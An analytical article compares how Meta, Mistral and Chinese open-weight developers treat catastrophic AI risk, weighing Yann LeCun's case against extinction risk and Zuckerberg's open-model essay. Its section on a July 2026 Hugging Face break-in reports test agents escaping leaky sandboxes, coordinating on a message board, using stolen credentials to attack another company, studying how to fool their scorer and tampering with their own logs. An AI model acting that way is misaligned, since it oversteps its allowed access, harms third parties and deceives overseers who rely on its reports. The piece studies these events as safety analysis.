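# Open-weight AI developers and catastrophic risk: Meta, Mistral and China compared

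## What open-weight developers are and what counts as catastrophic risk

An open-weight AI developer is a company that puts its trained models on the internet for anyone to download and run. The best known are Meta in the United States, Mistral in France, and a group of Chinese firms that includes DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Rivals such as Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their strongest models but keep them on servers they control. Open-weight developers defend their practice as good for freedom, science and often safety. Critics answer that people who want to do great harm can download the models too, and that the developers have little power to stop them.

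The open-weight developers don't all agree about that danger. They also work under three legal systems and make money in different ways. Comparing them can help show whether a shared belief in openness leads companies to similar safety priorities, or whether business and law explain more of what they do.

### Weights, and what a download allows

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is a very large mathematical function. Its weights are the numbers that determine its output for a given text input. Training adjusts these numbers over enormous amounts of text until the outputs become useful. The program that runs the model is short by comparison, and the weights hold almost everything the model has learned. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro has about three trillion weights.

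The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who downloads the weights gets the trained model without paying to train it.

Developers choose how much access to give to a model. They can keep it entirely to themselves, offer it through an app, or sell access through an API, which lets other people's software send requests to the model. Some also let customers fine-tune a model through the API, which means training it further on their own examples. In all these cases, the model runs on machines the developer controls, so the developer can monitor requests, block a user, fix a fault for everyone at once, or switch the model off.

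Downloading the model ends that relationship. The new holder can run it on a private machine, which keeps sensitive data on site, and can inspect its internals, fine-tune it and share the altered version. Bengio and colleagues say the benefits include medical note-taking and adapting models to neglected minority languages. Researchers who could never afford to train such a model can also study how it works.

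The same powers let a user strip out the safeguards, the training and filters meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. The download doesn't include filters that run on the developer's servers, and further fine-tuning on harmful examples can undo refusals trained into the weights. Meta allowed for this when it released Muse Spark Open in October 2026. The model's documentation, quoted in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026), describes extra safety training for a model that may run "without system guardrails" and recommends that whoever deploys it add some. Nobody can enforce that recommendation or recall the downloaded copies.

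### Why open weights are usually not open source

Companies often call these releases "open source", but the term has a stricter meaning. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, extended that definition to AI in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*. It requires that everyone be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes.

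People need certain materials to exercise those freedoms, so the definition also requires the developer to publish the parameters (the weights and related settings), the complete code used to train and run the system, and information about the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". The developer may withhold data that it cannot lawfully share, but must describe where the data came from and how it was selected, labelled and filtered.

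Most well-known open models fail this test. OSPO Alliance (2025), a European network that promotes open source in organisations, listed Meta's Llama and Mistral's Mixtral among the systems that do not comply. Missing data and code are the usual reason, but licences matter too. For example, Lambert reports that anyone who builds a product on Muse Spark Open must display the words "Built with Muse", that a company earning more than $20 million a month needs a separate licence from Meta to deploy the model, and that every user must accept a list of permitted and forbidden uses. The terms also cover text the model produces. Z.ai also publishes its latest open flagship under its own licence, according to *GLM-5.3*, the model's page on the sharing site Hugging Face.

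The Initiative's definition of open source requires that a licence allow use for any purpose, so a licence that bans weapons work does not meet it. A release can therefore fall short of the definition because the company wanted to protect its revenue or because it wanted to forbid something dangerous, and readers can't tell which from the label alone.

### What AI inherited from free software

The arguments for open AI models are much older than the models. The Open Source Initiative traces its four freedoms to the GNU Manifesto, the programmer Richard Stallman's 1985 call for software that everyone could share and change. The free and open-source software movements that followed held that inspection by many people finds faults a single owner would miss, that sharing speeds progress because nobody has to rebuild what already exists, and that no single owner should control a tool everybody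 depends on. The Open Source Initiative now makes all three claims for AI, arguing that openness helps auditors and accelerates safety research, competition spurs innovation, and wider access counters an AI "monoculture". These beliefs might be called the open-source worldview.

It is less clear how well these beliefs about open-source software apply to model weights. A programmer can find a mistake by reading source code, but weights are billions or trillions of numbers, and an outsider without the data and training code has to work out what a model does mostly by experiment. Bengio and colleagues conclude that open release makes it more likely, but not certain, that someone will find a harmful flaw. Flaws are also harder to fix, since the developer cannot make people who hold old copies install a corrected one. The belief about control carries over best, because a company that holds the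 weights can keep running the model whatever its original supplier later decides, even if nobody understands what the numbers mean.

### Who releases weights in late 2026

The table covers the six developers in the comparison. It gives the latest major open model from each, leaving aside small variants.

| Company | Country | Latest major open-weight model | Also keeps models closed? |
|---|---|---|---|
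| Meta | United States | Muse Spark Open (October 2026) | Yes: Muse Wonder |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Large 4 (October 2026) | It has done: Mistral Medium 3 (2025) |
| DeepSeek | China | V4.1-Flash (September 2026, updated October) | No current flagship |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.8-Max (August 2026) | Yes: Qwen4-Max |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights November 2026) | No current flagship |
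| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | China | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | For now: GLM-5.4 |

An "open-weight developer" is evidently a company that habitually releases its models' weights, though it may keep some models closed. Meta released Muse Spark Open days after unveiling Muse Wonder, a stronger closed model. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November without weights, which Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, presented as a departure from earlier Qwen flagships. The departure is smaller than that suggests, because Qwen3.8-Max, released three months earlier, was the first Max model whose weights Alibaba had published, according to PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum. Alibaba says that smaller Qwen4 models will be open.

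Timing also makes classification harder, because a model can be closed at launch and open a little later. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. Mistral also announced Large 4 before releasing it; The Next Web reported the release of the weights in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (October 2026). DeepSeek's next large model remains an open question. DeepSeek (2026) described V4.1-Flash as the smallest of a new family, with a V4.1-Pro still to come, and the October update covered in TechNode's *DeepSeek releases V4.1 Flash-1017 with stronger coding and agent capabilities* (2026) was again to the Flash model.

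These models are close to the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured the time from when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a combined index of ability to when the open model's weights came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release. Most other flagship releases since 2024 were two to six months behind. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues had reported a gap of about a year, but they used a different index, so the two figures don't show how fast the gap has closed.

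Both indexes measure general ability, which is only a rough guide to dangerous ability. Closed laboratories may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they never released. The lag still matters because if a closed model acquires a dangerous skill, a downloadable model may have something similar within months, unless its developer trains the skill out or withholds the model.

### Catastrophic risk and its two main routes

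Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, such as an epidemic started on purpose or the lasting failure of a country's power supply. There is no generally agreed threshold in deaths or dollars, but most of the harm AI does today falls well below this scale. Bengio and colleagues sort AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as damage to the labour market. Their first category includes fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images, which are serious for the victims but not catastrophic in this sense. Extinction risk, also called existential risk, is the chance that AI ends humanity. It is the extreme case of catastrophic risk, and people who consider it unrealistic can still take the risk of an engineered epidemic seriously.

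Misuse is one route: a person deliberately uses a model to do harm. Cyberattack offers an example with an open model. When the makers of the Firefox browser repair a security hole, the repair becomes public before every user has received the update, and anyone skilled enough to read it can work out where the hole was. The research group Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could do this work. As Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises the result, the model turned such repairs into working attacks on six Firefox releases, each needing only one click from the victim, at costs of around $1,000. (Firefox is itself open-source software. The many eyes on its code now include machine ones, and some of those work for attackers.)

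A browser attack shows that a model can supply scarce expertise cheaply. The attack is not a catastrophe, but similar help with biology could lead to one. Bengio and colleagues report that during 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to make biological weapons. Specialists call such help "uplift", meaning what an attacker can do with the model beyond what the same attacker could do without it. A release's marginal risk is the danger it adds to what existing models and tools already pose, and whether it adds much is a separate argument.

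The other route is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions in ways people cannot correct. Nobody has seen this happen on a catastrophic scale. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to keep its network running at all times. The agent works out that a shutdown would interrupt the service, so it copies itself to rented machines elsewhere and keeps running after the engineers turn off the original. Nobody intended harm, but the engineers can no longer stop the agent.

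Evidence on this route is thinner and more disputed. Models have become better at telling a test from real use and more prone to exploit loopholes in tests, and Bengio and colleagues warn that a dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed before release. An open model with such an ability would be harder to stop than a closed one, because its developer could shut down its own servers but not the copies running on thousands of strangers' machines.

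Misuse and loss of control require different safeguards. A developer can reduce misuse by removing dangerous material from the training data or training the model to refuse dangerous requests. To guard against loss of control, it needs ways to detect that a system is pursuing something nobody asked for, and a way to stop it. A company that says it takes safety seriously may be referring to either kind of work, or only to preventing offensive language and wrong answers.

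### Belief, policy and practice

Comparisons of these companies can easily confuse their leaders' beliefs, their stated policies and their actions. Leaders express their beliefs in interviews and social-media posts. Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued publicly and at length about extinction risk, but his opinions never bound the company. Companies state their policies in licences, model documentation and safety frameworks. A safety framework is a company's published set of rules for testing its most capable models and deciding whether to release them. A company's actions are the record of which models it released, after what tests, and which it withheld.

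Practice is the hardest of the three to fake, but companies rarely state the motive behind it. According to PyTorchKR, Alibaba's launch announcement for Qwen4-Max did not mention releasing the weights. A company would withhold weights if it feared misuse, but also if it wanted to sell access. Z.ai did give a reason for delaying the release of GLM-5.4's weights. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.4*, quotes its promise to publish them "after completing necessary safety hardening". Meanwhile, the company was selling the model, first to subscribers of its coding plan and from 2 December to developers generally, according to IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026). The hardening may be real, but without published test results, outsiders could not distinguish it from a period of exclusive sales.

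Public statements need similar care, because they are also advocacy. In July 2026 Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". OpenAI makes most of its money from closed models. Open-weight developers have equally clear incentives to promote openness. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) describes how Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing the weights would let other firms run the model on their own machines and spread it further than Moonshot could. A company in that position has good commercial reasons to praise openness, whether or not it believes in the philosophy.

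Self-interested arguments can still be right, and they have to be answered on their merits. But an open-weight developer's claim that openness is safe is weak evidence of what its leaders privately think, because they have reason to say so whether or not they believe it. An admission of danger from the same developer, or a decision to hold back a model it would have been praised for releasing, is stronger evidence of their views.

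## Yann LeCun's case that AI extinction risk is not real

Among defenders of open models, Yann LeCun has made the fullest case that AI will not wipe out humanity. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called computing's Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning, the technique behind today's models. Hinton and Bengio have since become deeply worried about extinction, but LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, a Fortune interview of 1 October, that it does not worry him "at all".

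### Whose views these are

LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025, but he had less authority than the title suggests. In July 2025 he told an audience that nobody reported to him and that he built no products, though he had some input on long-term strategy (transcript in dig.watch's *Steering the future of AI*, 2025). His input affected at least one decision, the release of the weights of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 language model. Meta's leaders debated the release every week, and LeCun and the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, argued hard for it until Mark Zuckerberg agreed, as LeCun recounted at the VivaTech conference in 2026 (covered in French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*).

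LeCun left Meta partly because of his low opinion of language models, according to Tech Europe's *The entire industry is digging the same trench*. He now leads AMI Labs, which builds "world models", systems meant to learn how physical surroundings behave. His 2026 statements therefore don't represent Meta's position. AMI Labs also stands to gain if language models prove a dead end. But he made the same prediction to TIME in January 2024, while Meta was training Llama 3, so his interest in the company cannot explain the belief.

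### The argument and its two comparisons

LeCun's interviews and talks add up to an argument with five premises:

1. Language models do not understand the physical world, so they cannot reliably plan or foresee what their actions will cause.
2. Intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate.
3. Progress is gradual, so people can fix faults as they appear.
4. Engineers can build machines that pursue set objectives and cannot go outside built-in limits.
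5. The real danger is that a few companies will control what people know.

Premises 1 to 4 are reasons to think the catastrophe won't happen. Premise 5 is a reason to think that restricting open models, a remedy some worried people favour, would make things worse.

In July 2025, LeCun said an AI system was about as likely to do something dangerous to at least some people as your next jetliner was to blow up. Engineers made jets reliable over decades, and he expects the same of AI. The moderator, Nicholas Thompson, objected that aviation is one of the most regulated industries in the world. LeCun replied that AI for medical diagnosis or driving already needs government approval, and that chatbots don't because the risk of major harm from them is small.

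LeCun also compares language models to the printing press, which brought mass literacy and the Enlightenment. He sees both as technologies that spread knowledge but do not generate it. At VivaTech he likened people who would block open models to the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire, which resisted the press. The Ottoman authorities did not license a press for Turkish books until the 1720s, nearly three centuries after Gutenberg.

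### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The break-in is the best evidence so far on several of LeCun's premises.

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skill with ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in which an agent has to attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to see the full extent of their abilities. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without direct internet access, but the sandboxes were connected to an internal server that fetched software packages from the internet.

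The trouble began in training, two months earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first sign to 12 May, when an agent left a note on that server asking other agents for a missing file. Agents began using the server as a message board, and on 26 May one of them reached the internet through it. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled a server outage in early July did not understand its significance. They rebuilt the server, which happened to wipe the board. On 8 July, the day OpenAI says the repair was finished, agents set up a new board and got back onto the internet.

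On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials already exposed online and shared them with the other agents. A day later agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers, using previously unknown flaws. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised no alarm until 19 July, and the company traced the attack to its agents the next day. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that investigated at OpenAI's request, counted 1,200 agents on the message board and 700 in the attack.

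METR and Redwood found that the agents spent most of their effort learning how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Early accounts, including OpenAI's own (2026), held that the agents were looking for the test's answers. In fact, they already had a way to produce answers without solving the tasks, but they expected the scorer to catch them. Some also tampered with the logs of their own actions. All this effort was unnecessary, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had obtained its answer.

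### Whether bad sandboxes explain it

LeCun told Forlini that the incident was "totally preventable". He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed".

LeCun has a good case about the sandboxes. The supposedly isolated agents could reach a server with internet access, the company missed early warnings, and its monitoring failed for more than a week. Fortune (2026) also supported his case soon after the attack, noting that OpenAI had turned off safety limits on purpose and that the models were not pursuing a goal of their own choosing. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argued that the agents simply lacked proper restrictions, and blamed the panic on a readiness to believe AI companies' stories about their own products. But Higgins goes too far in rejecting the word "cheating", given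 the altered logs.

LeCun's claim that the agents did what they were asked is much weaker. Nobody asked them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks, and some of the agents noticed this too. One reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", but weighed that against its goal of finding a solution. Another held back because its instructions did not cover an outside company, until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

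LeCun is right in a looser sense, because training had rewarded the agents for succeeding at tasks and they were trying to succeed. But bad sandboxes only explain how the agents got out, not why they were trying to. A model that attacks other companies unless someone contains it is an example of what people who fear loss of control have been describing, a system that pursues the goal it was given by means nobody wanted. The blogger thezvi concludes in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* that better infrastructure will not be enough, that training itself has to change, and that nobody yet knows how to change it.

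LeCun's explanation also fits badly with his support for open weights. After the attack, OpenAI could lock away the research model that had led the attack. If the weights had been public, everyone running the model would have needed a secure sandbox, which OpenAI, one of the world's richest AI companies, had just failed to build. OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable abilities soon.

The Hugging Face intrusion partly supports LeCun, who told TIME in 2024 that the answer to badly behaved AI was "my good AI against your bad AI". The company's security team and its own AI agents detected and stopped the intrusion, and they used open models to reconstruct what had happened. But by then the attackers had gained administrator-level access to several of its server clusters.

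### How the premises hold up

LeCun supports the premise about the physical world with arithmetic. In January 2024 he estimated that a large language model was trained on about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) at two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second, which comes to roughly 10¹⁵ bytes, or fifty times as much. By July 2025 he was estimating that the child and the largest models had taken in about the same amount of data. His argument then rests on the kind of data, because text leaves out most of what a child learns by looking. His alternative, JEPA, trains a system on video to predict an abstract summary of what comes next and ignore the unpredictable detail.

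Hinton disagrees about language models, and has argued that a system can't predict the next word really well without understanding what the words are about. The Hugging Face incident suggests that the danger doesn't depend on who is right, because the agents needed to understand software and networks, not how a cup falls off a table. LeCun now partly concedes this. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reported that he said in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that current AI only replays what people already know, except in mathematics and software development. Software is a very large exception, since banks and power grids run on it.

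LeCun also complains that a language model spends the same amount of computation on every token, so it can't think longer about a hard question. But it can spend more computation on a hard question by writing more tokens. OpenAI found that agents using enormous amounts of written reasoning were mainly responsible for the break-in.

On domination, LeCun points out that many brilliant people have no desire to be anyone's boss. He says humans want power because they evolved as a social species with a hierarchy, whereas orangutans are solitary and have no such drive. TIME's interviewer replied that this is why humans are the dominant species and orangutans are not. Hinton argues that a capable system may seek control even without such a drive, because control makes almost any goal people give it easier to reach. Bengio similarly argues that an agent may try to preserve itself because it can't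 finish its task once somebody switches it off. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The Hugging Face Incident* traces such goals to the way companies train agents, since rewarding success teaches a model to want both success and whatever abilities make it more likely.

In a small example from OpenAI's findings, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting credentials and access that might be useful to the group. They only wanted a test score and kept getting in one another's way, so this was nowhere near a bid for power. LeCun may well be right that machines have no wish to dominate, but the break-in didn't require such a wish.

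The premise also does not cover a person who gives an AI bad goals on purpose. LeCun relies on good AI to counter this, and compares it to police and armies. Bengio has answered that attackers can have the advantage. Someone can prepare a pathogen in secret for months, while the defenders start work only when people fall ill.

Of LeCun's premises, gradual progress best fits OpenAI's response. The company called the incident a "warning shot", delayed some of its training runs, isolated its sandboxes more strictly and spent more on monitoring its agents' reasoning, which is the kind of response LeCun expects. Yet OpenAI had about eight weeks between the first note on the message board and the attack, and the one fix it made in that time failed. Abilities have also not arrived in the order he predicted. He expected machines to reach the level of a rat or a cat first, leaving time to make them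 safe before they matched humans. Instead, developers have built agents that discover unknown flaws in professional software but, on his account, still understand the physical world less well than a cat.

The premise also depends on faults appearing before release, which is less certain now that models are better at recognising tests. Open developers can't repair downloaded copies, so this premise is harder to reconcile with open weights than any of LeCun's others.

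The premise about built-in limits describes machines that don't yet exist. LeCun contrasts them with language models, which get their objective from a prompt and which he calls weakly specified. In his design, a machine "can do nothing else" but pursue its objective within its guardrails, though he admits that working out the right objectives and guardrails is "not a solved problem". OpenAI's sandbox was also a limit, and the agents found what its designers had overlooked. LeCun could fairly reply that a limit inside a machine's own decision-making is different from an external barrier, because the machine would have no reason to look for a way through. That holds only if the designers thought of everything they cared about, because the machine can harm whatever they left out while obeying every rule.

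In Seoul LeCun said that AI development is safer than building jets, given proper safety standards. The comparison has the same weakness, because those standards are missing. Aviation became safe because investigators studied crashes and regulators could ground a faulty type of aircraft, but nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded. He also said, correctly, that developers can fine-tune language models to avoid dangerous answers, but anyone with the weights can undo this with more fine-tuning.

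LeCun expects AI assistants to supply nearly everything people read and learn. *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that at the United Nations in June 2026 he warned that control by a few firms in the United States and China would be very dangerous for democracy and cultural diversity. Open release may or may not spread power, but even if it does, this is no evidence against extinction risk, since both dangers could be real. The comparison with printing works only as long as models do nothing but spread knowledge. It fails if a model can itself do things that a book can only teach, such as picking a lock.

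### Which premises need AI to stay weak

In July 2025, LeCun thought machines might match or surpass people in nearly every domain within a decade, though he could not imagine even a good path reaching human-level intelligence in under five years. He therefore argues both that today's systems are safe because they are not very capable and that future systems will be safe because engineers will design them well.

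LeCun's premise about the physical world supports only his first argument. So does his 2024 claim that language models "can't invent new things" and offer would-be makers of bioweapons nothing they couldn't find on Google. His premise that progress will be gradual requires AI to be weak for a time, because its faults have to appear while they are still small enough for people to survive. His premises about domination and built-in limits don't depend on AI being weak. His fear that a few companies will control knowledge requires AI to become powerful, because otherwise people wouldn't rely on it so heavily.

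Arguments that AI is too weak to be dangerous have held up poorly before. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* recalls that sceptics once said AI would be dangerous only if someone could "magically" obtain billions of dollars' worth of computing power. Companies later raised the money by ordinary means.

LeCun's two arguments don't cover systems that are already strong enough to do serious damage but lack his safe design. OpenAI's agents were such systems, and so is GLM-5.3, the downloadable model that turned Firefox repairs into working attacks. LeCun seems to see part of the problem, since at Davos in January 2026 he called agents built on language models "a recipe for disaster", according to Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with having "zero concerns" about that summer's rogue agents, unless by disaster he meant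 only products that don't work.

### What changed between 2023 and 2026

At a Meta event in June 2023, LeCun said it was "just preposterous" that people might accidentally create a superintelligence that escapes their control. Fortune (2023) reported him saying that people were "not stupid enough" to hand great power to systems they had not thoroughly tested in sandboxes. In January 2024, he again used the word "preposterous", this time for the idea that a giant computer would take over the world a minute after someone turns it on. In October 2026, he called an AI takeover science fiction.

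LeCun has kept his conclusion but changed his reasons for it. In 2023 he cited sandboxes as a reason for confidence, and by 2026 he blamed their poor design for what had gone wrong. In his defense, he had been talking about deploying systems, and OpenAI never planned to release the model that led the attack. But the harm reached another company during testing, which was supposed to prevent it.

He has also revised his view of what language models can do. In 2024 he said they could not plan anything they had not been trained on. In April 2026 he still told an audience that "AI sucks" and that fluent language fools people into thinking the systems are smart (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). Later that year, at VivaTech, he conceded that they were superhuman at translation and some coding, and in October he made the exception for mathematics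 and software.

None of this shows that extinction is likely, and nothing at Hugging Face came close to it. LeCun can reasonably say that today's models are not about to end humanity. But each concession about their abilities makes it harder to argue that they are too weak to be dangerous. "Zero concerns" then depends more on the safe design, which he says nobody has worked out yet.

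## Meta's position under Mark Zuckerberg, from Llama to Muse Spark Open

In April 2026, a few months after LeCun left, Meta added loss of control to the list of catastrophes it tests its models for. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, shares LeCun's fear that a few organisations will control AI, but does not dismiss catastrophic risk. He writes that humanity has to keep control of superintelligence (AI more capable than people), and has said since 2024 that some models might be too dangerous to release openly.

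### Open, then closed, then partly open

In a 2024 letter, written while Meta was releasing the weights of its Llama models, Zuckerberg argued that open source is "necessary for a positive AI future" because it spreads the benefits and keeps power from concentrating in a few companies (Fortune, 2025). He dismissed most of the safety critics' worries, according to TIME. But he also said on a podcast in 2024 that it might not be safe to "open-source" AI if its capabilities changed significantly.

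Meta turned that caveat into rules on 3 February 2025, when it published its first safety framework, the Frontier AI Framework (Meta, 2025). It had signed an international pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in May 2024. In the framework, Meta said it intended to keep releasing models openly, but it also described models it would not release and others it would stop developing. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote a memo on "personal superintelligence", a very capable assistant for every individual, and promised that Meta would be careful about what it open-sourced.

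Meta's next major model, Muse Spark, was closed. Meta launched it on 8 April 2026 after rebuilding its AI systems over nine months, and said the new methods could match its last Llama model with less than a tenth of the computing power, Fortune (2026) reported. Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include open models too, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). *Life After Llama* called the move to a closed model a significant loss for the many developers who had built projects on Llama.

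On 10 August Meta opened the weights of a less powerful model, Muse Glimmer, and promised to do the same for a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks (Axios, *Zuckerberg*, 2026). By 2 September it had released Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would open that model's weights (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October. Meta called it the most capable American open-weight model, but Meta's closed model, Muse Wonder, was stronger. So Meta has gone back to releasing weights, but it has not promised to release those of its best model.

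### Balance of power as the foundation of safety

Zuckerberg's fullest statement is Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of about 6,500 words that appeared the same day as Muse Glimmer. He begins his case on safety by arguing that, because people disagree, any single superintelligence would have to put some people's values ahead of others' and so could not be benevolent to everyone, however long engineers worked on it. Democracies deal with the same problem by dividing power among people and institutions that check one another. Zuckerberg wants to divide superintelligence the same way, by giving it to everybody.

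He supports this with thought experiments. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they could win in court even when they were in the wrong. If everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now, because today one side can often afford a much better lawyer. If only one person had a superintelligence for hacking, almost no computer would be safe, but if everyone had one, people would use it to find and fix security holes in their own systems.

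Hacking differs from a court case, where there is a judge and both sides have to turn up, because a hacker chooses the time and the target, and many victims will not have fixed the flaws in their systems. Zuckerberg seems to recognize this, because he adds that defenders must always have more power and resources than the people they hold in check, sometimes including more advanced models. He proposes that AI companies lend engineers to the government to secure critical systems, and that they hand over unfinished versions of new models so this work can start before release. His argument therefore depends on defenders having an advantage, which equal access alone would not give them.

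Zuckerberg is more tentative about biological and chemical weapons. He says there are few precedents to show how likely an attack is, and notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but rarely have. He wants governments to control physical materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling knowledge, and to speed up the approval of treatments. If harmful examples begin to appear, he writes, "we should adjust our strategy". In Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, Casey Newton objects that Zuckerberg never explains what he would do about "a harm we can't iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic. (Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor of Meta.) The objection is serious, and open release strengthens it, because Meta could change its strategy after a first attack but could not recall the model used in it.

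Zuckerberg finds it "surprising" that so many people building AI predict disaster, and does not understand why anyone who expects AI to make most of humanity irrelevant would rush to build it. He also thinks their usual remedy, keeping the strongest systems in a few trusted hands, is dangerous. In his view, the worst case is a leading laboratory keeping its powerful models for itself, because no other system could then check them.

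### Alignment and self-improving AI

In the essay, Zuckerberg treats extinction risk as a question of who holds power over AI. He thinks "alignment", the work of making AI do what people want, means that each agent should share its user's goals within legal and safety limits. He reasons that people will not trust an agent with their private affairs if it acts against their interests. If billions of people come to use agents this way, he concludes, the companies must "by definition" have solved alignment.

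This assumes that people can tell when an agent deserves their trust, but billions of people can adopt a product that works well on ordinary days and fails badly on a rare one. An agent that faithfully serves its user also does nothing to protect other people from a user who wants to hurt them. For that protection, Zuckerberg has to rely on the legal and safety limits, which anyone with the weights can try to remove.

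Zuckerberg is more candid about the risk from AI systems that improve themselves. He writes that a laboratory that does not let its AI improve itself will fall behind, but that a self-improving system might find ways to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity. It could then become more powerful than everyone else combined, the single superintelligence he fears. He proposes that companies build enough computing capacity to devote "the significant majority" of it to people's own goals and the rest to self-improvement.

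If a self-improving system with 1% of the world's computing power became 100 times as efficient while everyone else's systems stayed the same, it would have the equivalent of 100 units against their 99. Reserving 99% of the hardware for people would not have preserved the balance. Zuckerberg could answer that rivals copy AI advances within months, as he says elsewhere in the essay, or that several laboratories would reach self-improvement together. The balance would then depend on how quickly others catch up, which he does not estimate for a system that is itself getting faster.

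### Open models and Meta's board

The essay calls open source "a positive and important force" against centralisation and promises that Meta will "resume releasing some open source models soon". It opposes restrictions on foreign open models and defends distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. It also cites the July break-in at Hugging Face, where the defenders used open models, as evidence that wide access helps security.

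But most of the argument is for wide access, which Meta could provide through a free app while keeping the weights. Everyone could then have the superintelligent lawyer, but Meta could still change or withdraw it. Zuckerberg's worry about concentration should therefore lead him to open weights more often than his promise of "some" models suggests. The word "some" also leaves room for the caution he expressed in 2024 and 2025.

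Zuckerberg writes that neither he nor anyone else should be the sole decision-maker on how superintelligence is deployed. Meta's independent directors will therefore approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. He urges other companies to adopt something similar. This is a real formal constraint, but Meta is founder-controlled, as he acknowledges, so the directors who check him hold their seats through votes he controls.

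### The reception, and Zuckerberg's reply

Some readers agreed with Zuckerberg's principle but did not trust him to act on it. Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026) says in its headline that he is the last person anyone should trust to deliver it. Newton observes that the policy proposals in Zuckerberg's essay closely match Meta's commercial interests. They call for faster data-centre construction, fewer limits on training data, and legal protection for distillation, which would let Meta learn from its competitors' models. Newton also points out that Dawn Song, a Meta vice president, had joined more than 1,100 AI company employees in July in calling on the US government to develop a framework for slowing AI development.

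In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI called for "pacing" AI development. Yank-Jacobs (2026) notes in *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* that Zuckerberg did not join them, and argues that this matters more now that Meta's models are competitive, because a rival that puts speed first can make it harder for other developers to be cautious.

Zuckerberg came closest to answering in a post on X that month (Zuckerberg, 2026). He argued that companies already have good reasons to be careful, because customers reject agents that don't do what they ask and companies can be held liable for harm. He said Meta had delayed its Muse assistant by several months to work on safety and security without asking anyone else to wait, that it already used independent evaluators in several areas, and that it had committed most of its computing power to serving people.

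The delay deserves some weight, since it presumably cost Meta money. The incentives he describes work best against faults that customers notice and courts can trace. They work less well against an epidemic, whose victims may never have used the product and whose costs could exceed what any company could pay.

### How Meta's framework decides

Meta's safety framework is more specific than Zuckerberg's essay, and in places more cautious. The second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dates from 7 April 2026. It applies to new models that are likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than existing ones, or about as capable as a model Meta has already judged dangerous without safeguards. It also applies to any model whose training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

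Meta begins with the outcomes it wants to prevent. An outcome has to meet four criteria:

- **Plausible:** Meta can describe a chain of causes and simulate part of it.
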